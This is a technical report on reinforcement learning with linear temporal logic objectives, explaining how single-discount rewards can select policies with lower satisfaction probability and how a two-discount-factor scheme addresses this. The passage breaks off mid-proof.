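# Discount Factors and the Probability of Satisfying Temporal Logic Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

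## Temporal logic tasks, automata and discounted return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance. A designer usually sets the task by assigning numerical rewards to the situations the agent can reach, and the learning algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A designer can also specify the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how a process unfolds over unlimited time, such as "the pole always stays up" or "the car eventually reaches the goal". Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying that systems behave as intended.

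An infinite run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. When chance affects the run, the natural aim is to maximise the probability of satisfaction. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximise a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less, at a rate set by the discount factor γ. Translating the first aim into the second is easy to get wrong, and a policy that maximises the discounted sum can fail a task that another policy completes with certainty.

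### Policies, runs and formulas

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′ next. At each step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment draws the next state based only on the current state and action. Repeating this forever produces an infinite sequence of states, called a run. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state.

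Each state also carries labels, the basic facts that hold there. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, work with a dot that moves around a plane containing a yellow, a red and a blue zone, and the labels y, r and b mark the zones the dot is currently in. (It helps to think of the plane as a fine grid, so that the number of states is finite.)

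LTL builds formulas from such labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a few operators about time. As Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) explain in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, X φ holds if φ is true at the next step, F φ if φ is eventually true, G φ if φ is always true, and ψ U φ if φ eventually becomes true and ψ stays true until then. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ is never false. Yang and colleagues write three classic control problems in this notation: G *up* for balancing a pole on a cart, F *goal* for getting a car up a mountain, and FG *up* for swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there.

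FG y holds if, from some moment on, the dot is always in yellow. GF y holds if, at every moment, the dot will still visit yellow at some later time, so it visits yellow infinitely often but may leave in between.

The rest of this report uses two tasks as examples. The first is to reach the yellow zone and stay there, written FG y. The second is to alternate between yellow and red forever without entering blue, which Voloshin and colleagues write as GF(y ∧ XF r) ∧ G ¬b. The left half holds if, infinitely often, the dot is in yellow and at some later step in red, which is equivalent to visiting both zones infinitely often. The right half rules out blue at every step.

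Once the policy is fixed, only chance decides which run occurs, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that this run satisfies the formula. For a task like FG y, watching a finite part of a run can give evidence about whether the run satisfies the formula but cannot prove it either way, as Voloshin and colleagues point out. A dot that has stayed in yellow for a million steps may leave on the next one, and a dot that has not yet reached yellow may still arrive.

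### Tracking a task with an automaton

An algorithm cannot inspect an infinite run, so it needs a running summary of progress on the task. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (from here on, the automaton) provides one. This finite machine reads the run's labels one step at a time and changes state accordingly. Some of its states are accepting, and it accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often, a requirement called the Büchi condition. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, and software can construct it. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Rabinizer 4 to do this.

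Three states are enough for FG y. The machine starts in state 0 and can stay there whatever it reads. State 1 is accepting, and the machine stays in it as long as it reads yellow. State 2 is a sink. The move from 0 to 1 is a jump transition, which the agent can take at any step without the machine reading a label. By taking it, the agent bets that the dot will be in yellow from then on. The agent can bet only once per run, because if the dot later leaves yellow, the machine moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there.

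The alternating task needs no jumps. The machine starts in state 1, which is again the accepting state, and moves to a sink, state 3, as soon as it reads blue. The rest can be done with two waiting states, one in which the machine waits for yellow and one in which it has seen yellow and waits for red. Reading red in the second waiting state returns it to state 1. At the next step it leaves state 1 to wait for yellow again, or for red if that step is already in yellow. Each return to state 1 completes another round, so infinitely many returns mean infinitely many rounds.

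The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton together. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. An ordinary action moves s at random according to P, and moves q according to the label. A jump leaves s unchanged and moves q with probability 1. The pair is accepting if q is accepting.

Pairing the MDP state with the automaton state builds the memory the task requires into the state itself. In the alternating task, a dot halfway between the zones should head for red if it was last in yellow, and for yellow if it was last in red. The dot's position and the automaton state together determine which way to go, so a memoryless policy is enough on the product. Bozkurt and colleagues state a lemma that a memoryless policy maximising the probability of the Büchi condition on the product gives a finite-memory policy in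 the original MDP that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The lemma rests on earlier work by Salomon Sickert and co-authors.

The lemma does not hold for every automaton with free choices, because making those choices well may require knowledge of future events, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) explains. Suitable limit-deterministic constructions avoid this difficulty. Even with these, a single policy can satisfy the formula without satisfying the Büchi condition. If the dot settles in yellow and the agent never jumps, FG y is true of the run, but the automaton stays in state 0. This does not affect the maximum, because some other policy makes the same movements and also takes the jump.

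The construction enlarges the state space. On a grid of 20 cells, Bozkurt and colleagues get a product of 80 states from an automaton with 4 states, and one of 940 states from an automaton with 47. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes how a learner can avoid building the product beforehand by updating the environment state and the automaton state separately as it goes and combining them.

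### Where a run ends up

Under a fixed memoryless policy, the product becomes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of moving from one state to another are fixed. The chain has one or more recurrent classes, often called bottom strongly connected components. A recurrent class is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which every state can be reached from every other. A class is accepting if it contains at least one accepting state, and rejecting otherwise.

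In a finite chain, a run enters a recurrent class with probability 1. Every state has a path into such a class and there are finitely many states, so there are a number of steps n and a probability p > 0 such that, from any state, the run enters a recurrent class within n steps with probability at least p. The probability that it is still outside after kn steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The same reasoning inside the class shows that the run visits each of its states infinitely often with probability 1. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states both facts as a single lemma.

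A run that enters an accepting recurrent class visits an accepting state infinitely often, so it satisfies the Büchi condition. A run that enters a rejecting class fails the condition because it can visit accepting states only finitely many times before entering the class and never afterward. The satisfaction probability of a fixed policy therefore equals the probability that the run enters an accepting recurrent class.

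An example from Bozkurt and colleagues illustrates the identity. A robot must reach one of several safe cells and remain there while avoiding unsafe cells, and on each move it slips sideways with probability 0.2. The shortest route from one corner takes it through an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. Entering an unsafe cell puts the automaton in a trap, which belongs to a rejecting class, so a policy that follows this route and otherwise succeeds has a satisfaction probability of 0.8. A longer route brings the robot to a safe cell with probability 1. The longer route is better by satisfaction probability, which does not take route length into account.

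The argument relies on a finite state space. Guarantees for learning LTL tasks in continuous state and action spaces remain an open problem, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

### Discounted return

Reinforcement learning has its own standard of success. Let r(s) be the reward in state s, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted return of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

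r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

and the value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return of a run that starts there.

Discounting serves two purposes. The first is to keep the sum of rewards finite. Without discounting, a run that earns 1 at every step and a run that earns 1 at every tenth step both have an infinite sum, so the sum cannot rank them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ below 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound in its opening chapter on the subject.

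The second job concerns learning. Values obey the Bellman equation: the value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the average value of the state that comes next,

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and P(s, s′) is the transition probability under the policy. To find the best policy, one replaces the average by the average under the best available action. An algorithm can start from any guess at V, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat.

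This works because each update brings any two guesses closer together. If their largest disagreement in any state is d, the rewards cancel after one update, and the new disagreement in each state is γ times an average of old disagreements, so it is at most γd. An update with this property is called a contraction. Updating leaves a solution unchanged, so if both guesses were solutions, d would be at most γd, which forces d to be zero. The equation therefore has only one solution. After n updates, the distance from any starting guess to that solution is at most γⁿ times the original distance. At γ = 1 the argument fails, because a disagreement of d may stay at d.

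The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. Chen and colleagues describe it as proportional to the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight. Computing time also depends on it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives an upper bound of 1/(1 − γ) times log(e/ε) on the number of updates needed to reduce an error from e to ε. The table works this out for two discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues used together in their experiments.

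| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | 100 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Steps until a reward has half its weight | 69 | about 69,300 |
| Steps that hold 99% of all the weight | 459 | about 460,500 |
| Updates that suffice to cut an error of 1/(1 − γ) to 1 | about 460 | about 1.15 million |

A discount factor close to one thus buys a longer view at the cost of slower learning.

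### Infinite tails and finite prefixes

The most direct way to bring the two standards together is to reward the agent for visiting accepting states. The single-discount reward gives 1 at each accepting state of the product and 0 elsewhere, and applies the same γ at every step. This is appealing because a run collects no more reward once it is in a rejecting class, but keeps collecting it forever in an accepting class. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, trace a scheme of this type, with a constant reward and a constant discount, to 2019 work by Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and co-authors. They consider it technically flawed because its optimal policy may not maximize the satisfaction probability.

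The trouble is that the two standards look at different parts of a run. Take a run of the product and replace its first thousand states, or its first billion, with any others, keeping the rest as it was. The set of states that it visits infinitely often is the same as before, so the verdict on the Büchi condition is the same too. Mathematicians call such a condition prefix-independent. (The formula itself may well depend on the beginning of the run, as G ¬b does. But the automaton remembers a visit to blue by sitting in its sink, so on the product the evidence of it is in the tail.)

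Discounted return, by contrast, depends mostly on early rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the steps after the first n contribute at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible return. For γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, that fraction is about 0.004%.

In one run for the task FG y, the dot starts in yellow, the agent jumps at once, and the dot leaves after 1,000 steps. This run fails the task, but with γ = 0.99 its return is 99.996 out of a possible 100. In a second run, the dot spends 1,000 steps elsewhere, then enters yellow, the agent jumps, and the dot never leaves. This run satisfies the task, but its return with the same γ is 0.004.

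Discounting can also change which policy is optimal for tasks that finish in finite time, depending on when episodes end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers the case of a single reward of 1 for success at the end of an episode. If all episodes have the same length H, discounting multiplies every successful return by γ^H, so the policy with the highest expected return still has the highest satisfaction probability. If an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, success at step T is worth γ^T, so a fast policy can have a higher expected return than a slower one that succeeds more often.

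Raising γ to 0.99999 puts the two FG y runs in the right order, with a return of about 995 for the failing run and 99,005 for the successful one. If the thousand steps become a million, the order flips again, and the failing run earns about 99,995 against 4.5 for the successful one. In general, the failing run earns more whenever it stays in yellow longer than the half-weight time in the table, which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 69,300 for γ = 0.99999. Every γ below 1 has such a time.

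## Three ways a single discount factor selects the wrong policy

The two FG y runs show that discounted return can rank a failing run above a successful one, but an agent chooses among policies, not runs. To make policies easier to compare, this section multiplies every return by 1 − γ and calls the result the score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Scores range from 0, for a run that never visits an accepting state, to 1, for a run that is in an accepting state at every step and so earns the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ).

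Some policies have a score equal to their satisfaction probability. Suppose a policy's first action leads with probability p into a loop of accepting states, and otherwise into a dead end, a non-accepting state that the run can never leave. The policy's satisfaction probability is p, and its score is also p if we count from the state after that action.

The score differs from the satisfaction probability if the accepting loop is far away, if failing runs pass through accepting states before failing, or if the accepting states in the loop are spread out. Each of these can make the agent choose the wrong policy, even when there are only two. Moving γ closer to one corrects the choice in the first two cases, but in the third it causes the error.

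### Delay

An agent chooses between two routes. The safe route always reaches a loop of accepting states, but only after 100 steps. The risky route reaches such a loop at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end. Their satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.9, so the agent should take the safe route.

The safe route gives reward 0 at steps 0 to 99 and 1 at every step from then on, so its score is (1 − γ)(γ¹⁰⁰ + γ¹⁰¹ + …) = γ¹⁰⁰. The risky route scores 0.9 whatever γ is. The safe route therefore scores higher only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9, which means γ above about 0.99895. It scores about 0.37 at γ = 0.99, well below the risky route, and about 0.905 at γ = 0.999, just above it.

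With a delay of k steps and a risky route that succeeds with probability p, the agent prefers the safer route only if γ > p^(1/k). Taking logarithms shows that the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must exceed roughly k/ln(1/p). For the example, that is about 950 steps, or nine and a half times the delay. If the risky route succeeded with probability 0.99, the effective horizon would have to be about 9,950 steps. The smaller the difference in safety, the closer γ must be to one for the agent to choose the safer route.

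The same arithmetic applies to the robot of Bozkurt and colleagues, which can take a short route that satisfies the objective with probability 0.8 or a detour that satisfies it with certainty. If the detour adds d steps, the robot takes it only if γ^d > 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the detour can add at most 22 steps.

That calculation treats the arrival times as fixed, but the robot's slips make them random. If a route reaches the accepting loop at a random time T, its score is the average of γ^T. This is at least γ raised to the average of T, because γ^T falls more slowly as T grows. At γ = 0.99, a route that takes 0 or 200 steps with equal probability scores 0.57, while a route that always takes 100 scores 0.37. A fixed delay therefore gives the lowest score for a given average delay, and a safe route with variable arrival times can be selected with a somewhat smaller γ.

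### Accepting visits before failure

A policy that spends its first ten steps in accepting states and then enters a dead end fails the task on every run. Its score is (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = 1 − γ¹⁰. Another policy immediately enters a loop of accepting states with probability 0.3 and a dead end otherwise, so it scores 0.3. At γ = 0.95, the failing policy scores 0.40 and is selected. The other policy scores higher only when γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.7, which requires γ above about 0.965.

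A small risk that recurs at every step has the same effect as ten visits followed by certain failure. Suppose a policy stays in accepting states but has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a dead end. It eventually slips with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But it makes 100 accepting visits on average, and its score is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 0.50, well above the gamble's 0.3, and the gamble scores higher only when γ is above about 0.9957. Someone who watched the policy for 50 steps would see no failure in about 60% of runs. In the alternating task, a dot that circles quickly between yellow and red and passes close to blue on each round behaves much like this.

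Raising γ helps here because a failing run makes only finitely many accepting visits. The unscaled return of a policy that always fails is at most its expected number of accepting visits, here 10 or 100, however close γ is to one. The unscaled return of the gamble is 0.3/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches one.

Delay and early visits can also act together. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) includes a 41-state test model of this kind, called "deferred". The agent chooses once between two chains of states. One chain has an accepting visit at every step but leads to a region where the run fails. The other has no accepting visits but leads to a region where the run succeeds. If both chains are n steps long, the value under the single-discount reward is 1 − γⁿ for the failing chain and γⁿ for the successful one. The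 agent therefore chooses the failing chain whenever γⁿ is below one half, which happens when the chains are longer than the half-weight time (69 steps at γ = 0.99).

Hahn and colleagues used the model to test a different scheme, in which every accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ and the agent maximises the probability of such an ending. In theory, the successful chain is better under this scheme for every ζ between 0 and 1. But Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, could not distinguish the two chains when ζ was close to 0, because runs on the failing chain almost always ended "successfully" before reaching the bad region. The policy mixed the two actions and satisfied the task with probability 0.5. As ζ rose towards 1, the estimates separated and the policy switched to the successful chain, satisfying the task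 with probability 1. The estimated value of the failing chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. Each estimate used 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. Early accepting visits can evidently mislead a learner with finite data even when the optimal policy is correct.

### Frequency of visits

The third example comes from Voloshin and colleagues. Action A leads with certainty to a loop in which every second state is accepting. Action B leads with probability α to a loop in which every state is accepting, and with probability 1 − α to a dead end. The Büchi condition requires only that a run keep visiting accepting states forever, regardless of how often. A therefore satisfies it with probability 1 and B with probability α, so the agent should choose A whenever α is below 1.

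The return of A is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and that of B is α/(1 − γ). Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the scores are 1/(1 + γ) and α. The agent chooses B whenever

α > 1/(1 + γ), or equivalently γ > 1/α − 1.

For α = 0.6 this means γ above 2/3. At γ = 0.5, A scores 0.667 and beats B's 0.6. At γ = 0.9, A scores 0.526 and loses, and its score falls towards 0.5 as γ approaches one. Raising γ is the right response to delay and to early visits, but a designer who raises it here to stop the agent from gambling only increases B's lead.

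By Voloshin and colleagues' formula, the agent takes B only when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). This threshold is larger than 1/2 for every γ below one, so there is always a range of α just above 1/2 for which the agent correctly chooses A. It does so at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, as just computed. Voloshin and colleagues therefore overstate the result in their figure caption, where they claim that the agent takes B for every α between 1/2 and 1 and "for any γ ∈ [0, 1]". The condition α > 1/2 is exact only in the limit as γ approaches one, and at γ = 1 both returns are infinite and the formula no longer applies.

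The formula does imply a weaker claim, that no single γ strictly between 0 and 1 is safe in every environment. For every α between 1/2 and 1, the agent errs at all γ from 1/α − 1 up to 1. So for any given γ, it errs whenever α is between 1/(1 + γ) and 1. Voloshin and colleagues need this claim for their argument.

The loss can be much larger than in this example. If the certain loop is accepting only at every d-th step, its score is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^d), which approaches 1/d as γ approaches 1. For γ near 1, the agent therefore prefers any gamble that succeeds with a probability above 1/d. In their introduction, Hahn and colleagues compare a guaranteed accepting transition every ten steps with a gamble that gives an accepting transition at every step with probability 0.5 and none at all otherwise. The first is better for the task, but the second scores higher under the single-discount reward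 once γ exceeds about 0.5005.

Whether this can happen depends on the task as well as the environment. In the alternating task, the automaton is in its accepting state once per round, so the score depends on how long a round takes. If the plane held a second pair of yellow and red zones, close together but reachable only past a stretch of blue, the agent might risk the passage once to make later rounds faster. The problem cannot arise for FG y, because on every successful run the automaton stays in its accepting state after the jump, so all accepting recurrent classes give the same reward. Each policy's score then tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches one. Since there are finitely many memoryless policies, some γ below one is high enough to select one with the highest satisfaction probability. The same holds for pure safety tasks such as G ¬b.

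### The three effects in one formula

The examples fit a common pattern. Suppose a policy enters, after k steps and with probability p, a loop in which the first state and then every d-th state is accepting. Let W be the expected discounted sum of all accepting visits outside that loop. The policy's score is

p · γ^k · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^d) + (1 − γ) · W.

The factor γ^k accounts for delay and tends to 1 as γ approaches 1. The last term accounts for early visits and tends to 0, because W is at most their expected number. The factor (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^d) reflects how often visits occur and tends to 1/d. The score therefore tends to p/d, the long-run average reward per step, whereas the satisfaction probability is p.

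The table gives the scores from the three examples, with α = 0.6 in the example of Voloshin and colleagues.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: safe route, 100 steps | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| Delay: risky route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Early visits: gamble | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Early visits: ten visits, then failure | 0 | 0.999 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
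| Frequency: A, every second step | 1 | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| Frequency: B, every step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent chooses wrongly in all three examples. At γ = 0.999 it chooses correctly in the delay and early-visits examples but wrongly in the frequency example, and at γ = 0.5 it chooses correctly only in the frequency example. The three examples can also be combined into a single environment, where chance decides at the start which choice the agent faces. The agent then chooses the safe route only if γ is above 0.99895, and chooses A only if γ is below 2/3. No γ meets both conditions, so at every γ the policy that maximizes the single-discount reward has less than the maximum satisfaction probability.

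### Rewards from Rabin automata

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) was the first attempt to learn LTL tasks from rewards of this kind. It instead translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has no free choices and a more complicated acceptance condition. The condition is a list of pairs of state sets (G, B), and the automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often.

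Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward for each pair: a positive number in G, a negative number in B, and 0 elsewhere, with one discount factor throughout. The designer finds the best policy for each reward, then checks the recurrent classes under each policy to see whether any of the policies satisfies the formula. They claimed as a theorem that if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty in B is large enough. In one test, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. They report that learning found a satisfying policy with rewards of +500 and −500 and γ = 0.98. They left open whether the method maximises the satisfaction probability when no policy reaches 1.

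Hahn and colleagues published two counterexamples to the theorem in 2018. One of them turns on having two pairs. The environment is a 2 × 2 grid with actions "rest" and "go". Going leads to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p. The agent succeeds if it settles in either neighbour of its starting cell and never enters the diagonally opposite cell. That is easy: go once, then rest wherever that leads. But each pair rewards settling in only one of the two neighbours. Under the reward for the row neighbour, an agent that lands in the column neighbour does best to leave again. From there it goes back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden cell with probability p. The probability x of finally settling in the row neighbour satisfies

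x = p + (1 − p)² x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

For the column neighbour, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p). If p is 1/2, both rewards lead to policies that succeed with probability 2/3, although going once and then resting always succeeds.

The weak step in the original proof is a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues left unproved because, they said, it follows readily from the definition. According to the proposition, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 must satisfy it through the same pair in all its recurrent classes. The policy in the grid ends in one of two recurrent classes, which are accepting through different pairs.

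The other counterexample needs only a single pair with an empty set B, so no penalty applies. The task is to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. One action in the starting cell guarantees success, and another is a gamble with a parameter p. If every accepting transition earns the same reward and all others earn 0, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble whenever p is above 1/2. The policy with the highest discounted return does the same once γ is large enough. This is the frequency effect, and the example of Voloshin and colleagues has the same threshold in the limit.

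Here the proof fails at another step. It compares the two policies in a recurrent class where the reward-maximising policy has got stuck, and assumes that a successful policy would collect rewards from there. In the example, no policy can recover once the agent enters blue. A policy that succeeds with certainty from the starting state can still be unable to collect rewards from a state it never visits.

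A different automaton for the same formula might list the trap in B, and a large penalty would then deter the gamble. The grid experiment of Sadigh and colleagues had a penalty of that sort. The theorem still fails, however, because it covers any Rabin automaton for the formula. Changing the automaton also doesn't help when the failure lies in the environment. Suppose the task is GF g and the environment has a pit that contains no green cell. When the robot is in the pit, the automaton stays in its waiting state forever. The designer cannot put that state into B, because successful runs also pass through it infinitely often. The robot therefore fails without incurring any penalty, and the comparison between frequent and rare visits is unchanged.

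### A constant reward for newly visited accepting sets

Limit-deterministic automata have no pairs, so there is no need to choose one in advance. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, used a version with several accepting sets, all of which a run must visit infinitely often. The agent receives a fixed positive reward for visiting an accepting set, then nothing for revisiting that set until it has visited all the others. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that maximising the accumulated reward also maximises the satisfaction probability.

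If the automaton has only one accepting set, every visit to it earns a reward, because the agent doesn't have to visit other sets in between. The design is then the same as the single-discount reward, and with any γ between 2/3 and 1 the agent takes the gamble at α = 0.6.

Later papers credit Hahn and colleagues with refuting this design, but this is hard to confirm from the two most obvious sources. Their 2018 paper argues only against the Rabin reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, January 2020) offers a remedy, which is to discount only when the agent has just earned a reward, but contains no counterexample to Hasanbeig and colleagues. The counterexample may be in other work the group published on the subject around that time. Regardless, the example of Voloshin and colleagues refutes the design, at least for γ below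 one.

Hasanbeig and colleagues replied to such criticism that their critics had overlooked that the algorithm is episodic, meaning the agent repeatedly restarts from the initial state, and that it allows a discount factor of exactly one. They refer to an appendix for the proof.

Setting γ to one is not enough by itself, because the outcome also depends on when episodes end. Suppose every episode lasts H steps. Without discounting, the return is the number of accepting visits. Action A collects about H/2 of them and action B collects αH on average, so the agent still chooses B if α is above 1/2. Suppose instead that an episode ends after a fixed number n of visits, or when the agent is stuck. Then A collects n and B collects αn on average, so the agent correctly chooses A. The second rule works because it measures the episode in visits, so the time between them no longer matters. *Certified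 Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), from the same line of work, allows for this directly by listing, among the ways to tune the discount factor, one that equals a constant below one where the agent receives a reward and equals one everywhere else.

*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) gives a counterexample unrelated to discounting. A robot moves between eight rooms that all open onto one corridor. It must enter two particular rooms from the corridor infinitely often, in any order, and never enter four others. The design of Hasanbeig and colleagues tracks which accepting sets the agent has visited to assign rewards, but it does not include this record in the product state. As long as the robot avoids the forbidden rooms, the corridor is always the same product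 state, so a memoryless policy that picks one fixed action there tries the same door every time. In the experiments of Oura and colleagues, this design learned a policy that failed the task.

A policy that chose between the two doors at random would enter both rooms infinitely often, so the failure concerns deterministic policies. Oura and colleagues fixed it by adding to each automaton state a list of the accepting sets visited since the last reset. The list resets once it includes every accepting set. With this change and γ = 0.95, Q-learning found a policy that satisfies the task.

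### What a discount close to one guarantees

Oura and colleagues also proved a theorem about their reward, which uses the same γ at every step. If some memoryless policy satisfies the formula on the product, then there is a γ* below one such that every algorithm that maximises the expected discounted reward with γ > γ* finds such a policy. This seems to contradict the frequency example, where action A satisfies the formula with certainty but no γ close to one makes the agent choose it.

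The contradiction disappears because Oura and colleagues count a policy as satisfying a formula if its satisfaction probability is greater than 0. In the frequency example, B satisfies the formula for every α above 0, so the agent's choice of the gamble is consistent with the theorem. If "satisfies" meant "satisfies with probability 1", the example with α = 0.6 would refute the theorem, because only A would satisfy the formula and the agent rejects A at every γ between 2/3 and 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues used the same definition in 2019, although their stated aim was to maximise the probability.

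The argument that removes the effect of early accepting visits also rules out policies that satisfy the formula with probability 0. Because of the record in the automaton, a recurrent class contains rewarded transitions from all accepting sets or from none. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0 can therefore earn rewards only before it enters a recurrent class. The expected number of these rewards is finite, so its return stays below a bound that does not depend on γ. If another policy enters a rewarded class with positive probability, however small, its return grows without limit as γ approaches one. For γ close enough to one, that policy has the higher return, so the failing policy cannot be optimal.

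The comparison excludes only policies that fail with probability 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the chosen policy any specific minimum probability of success above 0. For example, an agent might choose between a loop that is sure to succeed but is accepting only once every 1,000 steps, and a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.002 and is then accepting at every step. For γ above about 0.9984, the agent takes the gamble and fails 998 times out of 1,000. The theorem still holds because the gamble has a nonzero chance of success. In their conclusion, Oura and colleagues leave a method that maximises the satisfaction probability to future work.

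## Two discount factors, one for accepting states and one for the rest

Under the single-discount reward, a step spent waiting for the next accepting visit costs as much as the visit itself, because both multiply all later rewards by γ. This is why a certain loop with rare visits can lose to a gamble with frequent ones. Bozkurt and colleagues separate the two costs. In an accepting state of the product, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards shrink by the factor γ_B. In every other state the reward is 0, and all later rewards shrink by γ, the larger of the two factors. If G is the return from the current step and G′ the return from the next one, then

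G = 1 − γ_B + γ_B G′ in an accepting state, and

G = γ G′ in any other state.

Suppose a run is in accepting states at steps 0, 3 and 4 and in non-accepting states at steps 1 and 2. Its discounted rewards are 1 − γ_B at step 0, (1 − γ_B) γ_B γ² at step 3 and (1 − γ_B) γ_B² γ² at step 4. Each earlier step in an accepting state multiplies the reward by γ_B, and each earlier step in a non-accepting state multiplies it by γ.

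Bozkurt and colleagues treat γ_B as a function of γ and require that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tend to 0 as γ tends to 1. For example, γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) meets this requirement and gives γ_B = 0.99 for γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.999 for γ = 0.999999.

### Why the reward is 1 − γ_B and why γ must approach one faster

Imagine for a moment that waiting costs nothing. A run with b accepting visits then collects

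(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_B^(b−1)) = 1 − γ_B^b.

The return is close to 1 for a run that visits accepting states infinitely often and 0 for a run that never visits them, so it almost matches whether the run satisfies the objective. A failing run that makes a few accepting visits gets a small return, about 0.01 per visit when γ_B = 0.99. Because the reward includes the factor 1 − γ_B, returns lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared directly with probabilities.

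Waiting still lowers the value when γ is below one. In a loop with n waiting steps between accepting visits, the value at an accepting state is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ). The return builds up over roughly 1/(1 − γ_B) visits, which is 100 visits for γ_B = 0.99. During those visits the run also makes 100n waiting steps, which have little effect only if 100n is small compared with the waiting horizon 1/(1 − γ), or 100,000 steps for γ = 0.99999. The value is therefore close to 1 only if n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B), here n/1,000, is small.

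Under the condition on the ratio, this quantity tends to zero for every n. If 1 − γ were a fixed multiple r of 1 − γ_B, the value of the loop would tend to 1/(1 + rn) as both factors approached one. For r = 1, this limit is the familiar value 1/d for a loop that visits an accepting state every d steps.

### The limit theorem

Bozkurt and colleagues' main result is that, for every memoryless policy, the expected return from any state tends to the satisfaction probability from that state as γ tends to 1. They prove this by bounding the return from below and above.

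The proof starts by comparing single steps. Whatever the current state is, γG′ ≤ G ≤ 1 − γ_B + γ_B G′. Changing an accepting step to a non-accepting one therefore never raises the return, and the reverse change never lowers it. Complicated stretches of a run can then be replaced with simple ones in the proof.

Now take an accepting state s inside an accepting recurrent class. The run returns to s with probability 1. Let n be the average number of steps in between, and treat all of them as waiting steps, which can only lower the return. Replacing the random number of steps by its average lowers the estimate again, for the same reason that a fixed delay scores worse than a variable one. The value V of s therefore satisfies V ≥ 1 − γ_B + γ_B γⁿ V, so V ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ). Since γⁿ is at least 1 − n(1 − γ) whenever n is at least 1 (a smaller average can be rounded up to 1), it follows that

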